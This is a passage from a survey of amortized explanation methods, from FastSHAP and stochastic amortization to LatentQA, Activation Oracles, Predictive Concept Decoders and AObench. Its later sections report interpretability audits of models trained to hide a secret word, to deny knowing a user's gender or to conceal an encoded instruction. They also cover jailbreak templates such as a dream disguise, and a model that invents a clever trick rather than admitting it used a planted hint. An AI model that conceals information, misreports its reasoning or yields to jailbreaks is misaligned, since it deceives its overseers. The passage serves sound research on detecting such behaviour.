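The patient's position alone does not change the score, but a drain raises it by 0.6 if the network's input includes that the patient was lying down, and by only 0.3 without that information.

The drain's Shapley value averages what it adds over every order of arrival. It comes first in a third of the orders and last in a third. In the rest it comes second, half the time after the lung edge and half the time after the position:

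$$\phi_{\text{drain}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.6-0.3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.7-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.9-0.3) = 0.45$$

The lung edge always adds 0.2, so its value is 0.2. The position gets 0.15, half of the extra 0.3 that it and the drain produce together. The three values add up to 0.8, as they must (0.9 minus 0.1).

This took eight scores, and each additional feature doubles the number. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives a shortcut for linear models. If hidden features are set to zero, each Shapley value is the feature's weight times its value. Neural networks generally have no such shortcut. KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP that samples subsets, runs the target model 2,440 times by default to explain one image cut into 196 patches.

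### FastSHAP

The obvious way to train an explainer would be to compute Shapley values for thousands of inputs and use them as training targets. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid this with a result from 1988, which describes Shapley values as the solution to a least-squares problem. For any subset $S$, add up the values of its features and compare the total with the change in score that the subset produces. The Shapley values make the average squared difference as small as possible, given suitable weights on the subsets and the condition that all the values add up correctly. FastSHAP uses that difference as its loss:

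$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x,y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the score when the model receives only the features in $S$, and $\phi_i(x,y;\theta)$ is the explainer's value for feature $i$ of input $x$ and class $y$.

We can check this on the example, where the six subsets that contain one or two of the three features have equal weight. The correct values of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.15 give a total squared error of 0.09, while a guess of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.10. Even the correct values leave some error, because each feature gets one fixed value but the drain counts for more when the patient is lying down.

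Each training step therefore needs the target model's score on only a few random subsets, not a finished explanation. If the explainer's values don't add up to the required total, FastSHAP can spread the difference equally over the features. For example, if the explainer outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 but the total should be 0.8, each value drops by 0.1. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step brings the values closer to the true ones.

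Most networks cannot process an input with missing features, so by default FastSHAP trains a second network, called a surrogate, to reproduce the target model's output from randomly masked inputs, much as REAL-X trains its predictor. The best possible surrogate gives the target model's average output over all inputs that share the visible features. This is the observational reading of SHAP from the first section.

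On four datasets with 12 to 96 features, other estimators had to run the target model at least 200 times per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The table gives running times in minutes for two sets of photographs.

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 693.6 | 146.5 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 453.7 | 1,089.5 |
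| Explaining 1,000 images with Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Including training, FastSHAP takes less total time than KernelSHAP after about 1,530 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette. It has no such advantage over Grad-CAM, which needs no training and explains 1,000 images in about 20 seconds.

Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for these images, so Jethani and colleagues removed or kept the patches each method ranked highest and measured how often the classification stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP did best of eight methods when they removed the top patches. When they kept only the top patches, FastSHAP scored 0.78 and KernelSHAP with the same surrogate scored 0.86. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values and would have scored about equally if both were accurate, so at least one must have made substantial errors.

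### Training on noisy answers

In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) returned to the obvious approach but replaced accurate Shapley values with quick, noisy estimates. In the example above, we could pick one random order and record what each feature adds. The drain adds 0.3 in half of the orders and 0.6 in the other half, so every such estimate is wrong. But an explainer that minimises squared error does best by predicting their average, 0.45, which is the correct Shapley value.

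More formally, let $a$ be the true explanation and $\tilde a$ a noisy estimate that is right on average. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi_\theta(x) - \tilde a \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi_\theta(x) - a \rVert^2 + N$$

where $N$ is the variance of the noise. The explainer's weights don't affect $N$, so both losses have the same minimum. Noise slows training down but doesn't change what the explainer should learn. If the estimates are wrong on average, however, the explainer learns the wrong average, and the squared error that remains equals the squared bias.

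Each image in the experiments had only one noisy target, so the explainer averaged across similar images. When it was trained on targets from 512 KernelSHAP samples, its predictions were much closer than those targets to the "true" values, which came from KernelSHAP with a million samples. Across the settings tested, the explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although its targets used roughly a tenth as many. It was also more accurate than KernelSHAP with the same amount of computation, even with only 250 images to explain. Targets from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a known bias, produced poor explainers, as the theory predicts.

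With equal computing, noisy targets and FastSHAP's loss gave similar accuracy, but noisy targets have the advantage of working for any explanation with an unbiased estimator. Covert and colleagues also applied them to LIME and to data valuation, which measures how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy. The gains were smaller for LIME because the size of its attributions varies a lot between inputs. They warn that very high noise can still make training fail, and that it is hard to know in advance how much computing the targets need.

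### From numbers to sentences

The results of an existing method can also be sentences. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to predict the results of three procedures:

- Feature descriptions say what kind of text activates a sparse-autoencoder feature. The training targets came from Neuronpedia, a public database where language models have written descriptions such as "city names" from examples of text on which each feature is active.
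- Activation patching replaces one of the target model's activations with the activation from another input. For instance, the target model processes "Paris is the capital of", but with an activation taken from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and what it becomes.
- Input ablation removes part of the input. The target model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and the explainer has to predict its answer without the hint.

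In all three tasks the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\bigl(T(\mathcal{M}, q) \mid q\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $q$ is a question about the target model $\mathcal{M}$, $T(\mathcal{M},q)$ is the procedure's answer and $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the probability that the explainer assigns to it. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model to produce a given text.

For the first two tasks, the explainer also needs the feature or activation itself as input. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before its first layer, and Li and colleagues put the feature's direction in place of one of these lists. If the target model and the explainer use lists of different lengths, a linear map trained along with the explainer converts the direction to the explainer's length.

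The main target model was Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The explainers were Llama-3.1-8B itself, three related models and Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. One baseline copied the description of the most similar training feature. Another, SelfIE, inserted the feature into a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had not been trained to explain features, then asked the model what the feature meant, as if it were a word. SelfIE's results depend on how strongly the feature is scaled, so Li and colleagues tried five scales and kept the best result.

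They used two metrics. For the first, GPT-4.1-mini rates how closely a description matches the one in Neuronpedia, from 0 to 1. For the second, a language model called a simulator uses the description to predict where in a text the feature will be active, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The second metric needs no reference description, so it also works for whole activations and for the difference between two activations, neither of which appeared in training. The table shows all scores multiplied by 100.

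| Explainer | Match with Neuronpedia | Simulator: new features | Simulator: whole activations | Simulator: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target model) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
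| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia's own description | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Training clearly helps. The trained Llama-3.1-8B scores 76.2 on its own features, compared with 58.5 for copying the nearest description and 40.1 for prompting the model without training. Its descriptions also score slightly higher with the simulator than the Neuronpedia descriptions it learned from. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature as being about computing, but the feature responds to phrases such as "rather than", and the trained explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, they blamed the Neuronpedia label for about 43% of the failures and the judge for 11%. The explainer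 was clearly at fault in about 27%, and most of the rest involved features that are almost never active.

The judge is also imprecise. On 100 pairs of descriptions, it agreed exactly with a human annotator 64% of the time about which was better or whether they were equal. The published figure of 81.25% includes partial credit for near misses.

### Does a model explain itself best?

Li and colleagues test what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations.

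The table shows that the advantage extends to closely related models, not only the target model. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct match Neuronpedia as well as the target model does. When the target model was Google's Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version explained it better than it explained itself, scoring 57.1 against 43.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5 on the same features.

The gap between model families is largest on whole activations, where Llama-3.1-8B scores 49.7 and Qwen3-8B scores only 21.1, less than the untrained SelfIE prompt's 43.3. Qwen3-8B learned to describe the kind of feature it was trained on, but little of that carried over to other activations.

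The most likely reason is that related models use similar activations for similar text. On the same inputs, the similarity to the target model's activations was 97% for Llama-3-8B and about 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. The best evidence comes from Llama-3.1-70B, where the researchers could change the similarity without changing the explainer. When they first trained the linear map to align the two models' activations, the score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. The target model gets the same information from the activation as the other explainers, but it can already process activations in that format.

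This also saves training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for matching Neuronpedia, and Qwen3-8B reached 35%.

Self-explanation has an advantage in both directions on the other two tasks. An answer counts as correct only if the explainer predicts both whether the output changes and what it is afterwards.

| Target model | Explainer | Activation patching | Removing the hint |
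|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

It is less clear that the explainers do this by inspecting a computation. In the hint task they receive no activation, and a copy of the target model could work out how it would answer the question without the hint. In the patching task, removing the activation from the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 64.0% to 59.9%, which is still higher than Llama-3.1-8B's score with the activation. The explainer must therefore get most of the information it needs from the text of the question and its own weights. Separate tests are needed to show that an explainer's text adds information from the activations.

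Another limit, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the explanations may not describe the model that produces them. They keep the target model frozen and fine-tune a copy to explain it, so the explanations describe the original rather than the copy. This hardly matters to someone who wants to explain an existing model, but it matters more for a chatbot meant to explain itself accurately. LoRA partly addresses the problem by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, so a developer could switch on the extra weights only to produce explanations. Li and colleagues found that LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning.

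### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices for predetermined reasons, then asked the models about those reasons. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats that differ in floor area, ceiling height and three other attributes. Each character received five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without showing the models the weights.

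They then estimated the weights each model used from 50 new choices per character, and separately asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. In a second round of fine-tuning, they gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those the models used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
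|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, as guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, before training to report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native weights, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models could not guess the instilled weights (first row), so common sense does not explain the reports of those weights. The models also never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation, so they could not infer the weights by looking back at their choices.

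The native weights are the ones a model uses for characters that were not in its training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The model's reports of these weights improved, which shows that training a model to report its weights carries over to preferences nobody instilled. But common sense may explain part of the improvement, because the model presumably uses common sense to choose for Jean Valjean in the first place. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether another model could learn to report those weights equally well, so the study provides no evidence for or against the privileged access hypothesis.

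They also don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on the choices may have taught the models to use certain weights and, as a side effect, to report them. An accurate report is useful either way to an engineer who only wants to know the weights. But the mechanism matters to anyone who hopes the training will extend to other processes, and the experiments covered only choices between options with a few attributes.

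### Learning the explanation method itself

All these explainers copy a procedure that somebody chose in advance. We can also learn the procedure through training, if we have a way to score explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) scores them by how much they help a student model learn to imitate the target model, called the teacher. One student trains on a set of inputs and the teacher's predictions, and a second trains on the same examples with explanations added. The explanations count as useful if the second student agrees with the teacher more often than the first does on new inputs.

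Neither student receives explanations during the test, so a method gains nothing by encoding the teacher's prediction in the words it highlights. During training, a student can use the explanations by learning to attend to the highlighted words or to predict the highlights as a second task.

The test works with explanations known to be good. A student model that learned to attend to evidence people had highlighted in 600 film reviews reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 75.5% without the highlights. Among automatic methods, students learned most from attention and integrated gradients (a refinement of gradient saliency) and least from LIME and plain gradients. The choice of method matters because these methods disagree so much. LIME's top 10% of words overlapped with those of the other methods by only 11% to 16%, compared with 10% expected by chance.

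Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, turn this score into a training signal. Their method, SMaT, has two levels:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x), T(x)) + \beta\, L_{\text{expl}}(E_S(x), E_\phi(x))\bigr]$$

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{new } x}\bigl[L_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x), T(x))\bigr]$$

On the first level, the student $S_\theta$ learns to match the predictions of the teacher $T$ and to make its own explanations $E_S$ match those of the explainer $E_\phi$. On the second, the explainer changes so that a student trained in this way predicts the teacher's outputs better on new inputs. Training a student from scratch after every change would take too long, so Fernandes and colleagues alternate between one training step for the student and one for the explainer.

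The explainer combines the teacher's attention heads, each of which spreads its attention over the input differently, and learns only one weight per head. The film-review model has 48 heads, so its explainer learns 48 weights. The table shows how often the student agreed with the teacher.

| Task and number of training examples | No explanations | Best of five fixed methods | Learned explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
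| Film reviews, 500 | 81.7% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews, 2,000 | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Photographs, 2,250 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| Photographs, 9,000 | 85.2% | 85.9% | 86.0% |

The improvement is large for film reviews with few examples and small elsewhere. On a third task, judging the quality of translations, plain gradients did slightly better than the learned explainer at the largest training size. One advantage of learning an explainer is not having to know in advance which fixed method will work, since the best one changed from task to task.

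The learned explanations were also more plausible. They matched the words people had highlighted in movie reviews better than any fixed method, although training used no human explanations. But a good teaching score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. If the drain and the lung edge point to the same diagnosis on every X-ray, a student told to look at the lung edge will still perfectly predict the answers of a teacher that relies on the drain. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about judging explanations by this score alone.

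### What the explainer inherits

An explainer can average out its teacher's random errors, but it learns the systematic ones. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for films with a drain and 0.1 for all others, ignoring the lung edge. Half of all films show a drain, but 80% of those with a visible lung edge do. Under the observational reading of SHAP, knowing only that the lung edge is visible raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.74. For a film that shows both, the Shapley values are therefore 0.28 for the drain and 0.12 for the lung edge. Under the interventional reading, they are 0.4 and 0. Even with more training data, an explainer that exactly reproduces the observational values will credit the lung edge on every such film.

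The same applies to the Neuronpedia descriptions. Li and colleagues' explainer could correct the label on the "rather than" feature, presumably because the labels for similar features were better. If the labelling model had mislabelled all features of that kind in the same way, the explainer would have learned the same error, and that error would have scored as correct in the comparison with Neuronpedia.

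Direct measurements avoid this problem. When Li and colleagues remove a hint and record the new answer, the training target is what the model actually did. Plunkett and colleagues' weights are close to direct measurements, because the training choices were generated from them. However, the models learned these weights imperfectly. The correlation between the assigned weights and those the models actually used was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

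A measurement still shows only the effect of the specific intervention used. Patching in an activation from "Rome is the capital of", for example, shows how the output responds to that replacement, and a different replacement might give a different result. The explainer also adds its own errors, and even the best patching explainer was wrong 36% of the time. But anyone with access to the target model can check a prediction by repeating the intervention, and Li and colleagues recommend doing so whenever the stakes are high.

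## Training language models to answer questions about activations

Each of Li and colleagues' explainers learned one fixed task, such as describing a sparse-autoencoder feature. A more general explainer would take any activation from the target model and answer any question about it in plain words. To train one, researchers need activations for which they already know some answers. The easiest way to get such activations is to choose the text the target model reads.

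### LatentQA

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on questions and answers about activations. To create an example, they give the target model an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an ordinary question, such as "What color is the sky?" They save the activations and pair them with a question about the model's behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" They know the answer, "Like a pirate", from the instruction.

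The explainer starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the saved activations in place of some words, followed by the question. It is trained with the same loss as Li and colleagues' explainers.

An explainer that received activations from the instruction itself could learn only to recover the word "pirate" from them. For many examples, Pan and colleagues therefore provide only the activations from the ordinary question. These activations still contain information about the instruction because a language model's attention layers carry information from earlier words to later ones.

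OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the 16,732 examples, which cover goals, personas and facts stated in a passage. The activations came from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about halfway through the network. Pan and colleagues inserted them at the explainer's first layer, giving it as many layers as possible to process them.

In one test, the target model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous person, and the explainer had to identify the person from activations on the user's messages. GPT-4 did the same using the whole conversation, including the target model's replies. The explainer was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 on a list of 25 scientists and 2.7 points more accurate on a more varied list. SelfIE, the untrained method from the previous section, was at least 76 points less accurate than the explainer on both lists. None of these people appeared in the explainer's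 training data. But the hidden instruction contained the person's name, so the explainer may just have recovered text that GPT-4 could not see.

Pan and colleagues also use the explainer to change the target model. They pick a desired answer, such as "No" to "Is this biased?", and adjust the target model's weights to make the explainer more likely to give it. This was the only method they tried that reduced stereotyping by a statistically significant amount. This result suggests that the explainer responds to something in the activations that also affects the target model's output.

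### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained explainers of this kind on a much wider range of tasks. The prompt for an oracle gives the layer number, one question mark for each activation, and then the question. For three activations taken from layer 18 while a model processes a film review, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

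Replacing the oracle's own activation at each question mark caused trouble, because the activations there grew up to 100,000 times larger during training. Karvonen and colleagues instead add the target model's activation $v$ to the oracle's activation $h$ after the second layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, its length is 5. Both $v = (0, 200)$ and $v = (0, 2)$ are rescaled to $(0, 5)$, so adding either one to $h$ gives $(3, 9)$. The oracle therefore receives the direction of each activation but not its length. Researchers can insert activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjusting the scale each time.

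The training data had three parts:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions, from Pan and colleagues | 64,000 | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction |
| Classification | 336,000 | "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words came before or after these activations | The text itself |

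Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. If the target model reads "The ship left the harbour at dawn and headed north", the researchers could save the activations at "the harbour at" and train the oracle to produce "dawn and headed". The oracle never has to predict the words that supplied the activations, so it cannot succeed by recovering only those words.

Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on one H100 processor. Karvonen and colleagues also trained oracles for Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5.

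### Adding more datasets

Oracles trained on all three tasks did better than those trained on only the questions about instructions, or on those questions plus classification, in ten of 12 combinations of model and test. In the other two combinations, their results were within the margin of error of the best.

Adding datasets also adds examples, so a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B used 400,000 examples in each mixture. Devoting 60% of the examples to context prediction improved most scores, even though it left fewer questions with labelled answers. Using all one million examples improved them further. Both variety and quantity therefore helped, at least at this scale.

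Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features to the training data, but the results were mixed and generating the descriptions cost about $1,000.

### Tests far from the training data

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on activations from the original target model. They then applied it to copies of that model that had acquired hidden information or new behaviors through further training.

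Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT had been trained to play Taboo. Each gave hints for one secret word, such as "moon", but never used the word. The researchers sent each copy a message demanding the word, collected its activations, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" Other copies had been trained to assume that the user was a particular gender, male or female, and to deny knowing it. In a third test, Llama-3.3-70B followed an instruction written in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, and refused to reveal the instruction.

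The fourth test compared models before and after fine-tuning. Each of six models was fine-tuned on ordinary conversations mixed with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Karvonen and colleagues gave each model and its original version the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An agent built on GPT-5 used the oracle's answers to guess what the model had been fine-tuned on, and another model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

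| Test | Oracle | Best method that uses the model's internals | Best method that only prompts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% | No better than the oracle |
| User's gender | 97% | Lower than the oracle | No better than the oracle |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% | Better than the oracle |
| Topic of fine-tuning | About 2 out of 5 | About 2 out of 5 | Slightly lower |

The oracle did worse on the encoded instruction than the best prompting method, which starts a user's message with words such as "The secret is..." and lets the model finish it. This method needs no access to activations.

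The 21% on Taboo is far better than the scores of other methods that use the model's internals, but the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five. The score also depends heavily on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions scored 4.4% when it received activations from the whole message, and 21.6% when it received only the activation at the start of the model's reply. Choosing a better activation therefore helped about as much as all the extra training data. In a real audit, auditors wouldn't know the secret, so they couldn't use scores to choose the activations.

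A grade of 2 in the fine-tuning test means that the agent identified the topic, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was harmful. The oracle matched an earlier method, Activation Difference Lens, without the roughly 100 trial runs that method needed to set its strength. But the test was weak evidence about whether an oracle can find a harmful objective, because only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a noticeable rate (18%). The conference summary of *Activation Oracles* gives the example of asking an oracle for the hidden goal of a model secretly trained to manipulate users. The reported tests show that an oracle can sometimes do the much easier task of recovering a secret word or a topic.

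In another test, models learned biographical facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favourite food. The researchers shuffled the facts so that nobody could guess them from a name, then gave the model only a name and asked the oracle for the facts. Oracles for the three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but adding datasets made no clear difference to its score. These scores are low, but the models could state the facts only when the question resembled their training data, so the activations may have contained little information about them.

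In one example, which Karvonen and colleagues describe as anecdotal, asking a model ordinary follow-up questions about its own statements also worked about as well as using an oracle. They asked Qwen3-8B about a film and found three errors among 14 facts in its answer. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were errors.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle answers in plain words but doesn't show what in the activation led to the answer. To address this, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, split the explainer into an encoder, which reduces each activation to a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which answers the question from that list alone. This design is a concept bottleneck like that of Koh and colleagues, except that nobody chooses the concepts in advance.

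The encoder computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b)$$

where $a$ is the activation, a list of 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Multiplying by $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives a strength for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into 4,096 numbers for the decoder. The decoder is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra weights.

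The encoder picks concepts without receiving the question, so it has to pick ones that are useful for many possible questions. If it received the question, it could compute the answer and encode it in its choice of concepts, much as the selectors in an earlier section encoded a digit in the position of one pixel.

Pretraining uses ordinary web text, in passages of 48 tokens (words or parts of words):

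1. The target model reads the first 32 tokens.
2. The encoder receives the activations from tokens 17 to 32 and keeps 16 concepts for each.
3. The decoder predicts the last 16 tokens from those concepts, without access to the first 32 tokens.
4. Both networks adjust their weights to improve the prediction.

Nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any list during a run of 72 million tokens. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues added a loss term that moves unused concepts towards activations they almost match, which kept over 90% of the concepts in use.

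They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as marital status. They used only training dialogues in which the target model's answers to several questions all fitted the same assumption. This consistency makes the training answers better evidence of what the model represents than an instruction would be, since the model might ignore an instruction. The decoder was trained on 78 attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. With at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, it did about as well as a LatentQA explainer that received the full activations. A decoder that used the concepts of a sparse autoencoder did poorly, so training the encoder and decoder together mattered.

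More pretraining also made the concepts easier to describe, but the improvement slowed after about 100 million tokens. The encoder's concepts scored better than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text below 36 million tokens, but autoencoders with 50 active concepts scored higher beyond that. Huang and colleagues found the same slowdown when they trained autoencoders to preserve the target model's predictions instead of its activations, so the likely cause is the prediction objective, which may become too easy to provide much more information.

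### Detecting jailbreaks, hints and inserted concepts

Huang and colleagues first tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving instructions it would normally refuse. They applied three known templates to 50 harmful requests and asked what the assistant was thinking about. When the template disguised the request as a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking the target model, did so less than 30% of the time. On another template, bypassing the encoder and giving the decoder the full activations more than tripled its success rate, so the 16 concepts must have left out much of the information needed to answer.

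In the second test, the target model had to find a large prime, such as the 9,973rd, and the prompt contained the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used any shortcuts, the model usually made up a clever trick. The decoder revealed the hint most often when it received the full activations, and LatentQA was a close second. When the decoder received only 16 concepts per token, it had some success after 72 million tokens of pretraining but little before that.

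Both tests show that a decoder can reveal something the target model does not report, but they are weaker evidence that the decoder describes the model's reasoning. The hint and the harmful request are both in the prompt, so a decoder could recover the prompt from the activations and base its answer on the prompt alone.

The third test avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues gave the target model the harmless message "Hi." and added a direction for a concept, such as oceans, to its activations. Although the decoder had never been trained on altered activations, it named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the target model did. When they listed the concepts closest to each added direction, a sparse autoencoder's list contained more relevant concepts than the encoder's.

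### What the bottleneck adds to trust

Since the decoder receives only concepts, a reader can check which ones were active when it gave a surprising answer. Huang and colleagues asked the target model for help with 50 harmful tasks, and it refused, usually citing the user's safety. They then asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included "legal or formal contexts".

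This modestly supports the decoder's answer. The description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests. The decoder bases its answer on these concepts, so some agreement is expected. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily test why the model refused.

The other example has better evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error. This shows that dates affected the answer, which the concept list alone could not show.

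The encoder keeps 16 concepts for each token, so an answer about a 100-token prompt can depend on up to 1,600 concept strengths. These strengths are decimals, and Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a second network can use such decimals to recover information that the concepts' names don't cover. The bottleneck narrows down what could have produced an answer, but a concept's description may still leave out part of the information the decoder got from it.

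### Faults in use and AObench

Researchers who tried Activation Oracles found them hard to use. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) addresses three complaints published in March 2026. Oracles hallucinated, or made false statements. They also gave answers too vague to be wrong, and were hard to evaluate because of text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text.

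Bauer and colleagues trace part of the problem to Pan and colleagues' questions. Many are about details of a long instruction that may be impossible to recover from the activations provided. An oracle that has to answer anyway learns to guess or stay vague.

They made four changes:

- They wrote new questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. The answer had to be hard to guess from the text of the first part but plausibly available in its activations.
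- They replaced web text with the target model's own reasoning in the context-prediction task.
- They supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, a little over halfway through the network, instead of one.
- They doubled the strength with which the oracle receives each activation. In the earlier example, $(3, 9)$ would become $(3, 14)$.

They built AObench, a set of 11 tests, to measure the effect. Some require the oracle to state a fact, such as the number the target model is about to calculate or whether it is about to change its line of reasoning. Others check for hallucination and vagueness. One checks for text inversion by comparing the oracle's answers on activations taken from identical words in different contexts. An oracle that used only those words would give the same answer each time.

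The average score, on a scale where guessing scores 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, and the target model's own text alone raised it to 0.274. As Bauer and colleagues added the changes, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial. The same team designed the tests and the new training data, and both focus on written reasoning, so the improvement may be smaller on other material.

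Some of the oracles' apparent failures came from how people tested them. Oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but its AUC was 0.83, because it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. The oracle also did better with more activations, scoring 1.26 out of 5 with one and 2.10 with 50 when asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change its line of reasoning. Qwen3-8B did about as well as an oracle with 20 activations when it was given the text and asked the same question.

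Repeating a question is an easy way to catch hallucinations. On Taboo, the oracle's accuracy from a single activation was 46.6%. Keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, that means about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 correct and 534 wrong without the filter. The filter would not catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

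Two other results suggest limits to what oracles can add. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for specific tasks, and these oracles consistently matched linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to activations for a single question, but never clearly beat them. They also trained a model that received the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence because they ran the experiment only once, early in the project. If the result holds up, an oracle would still help find out what a particular activation contains, but would be no better at monitoring a model than a second model that reads the text.

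### Questions without known answers

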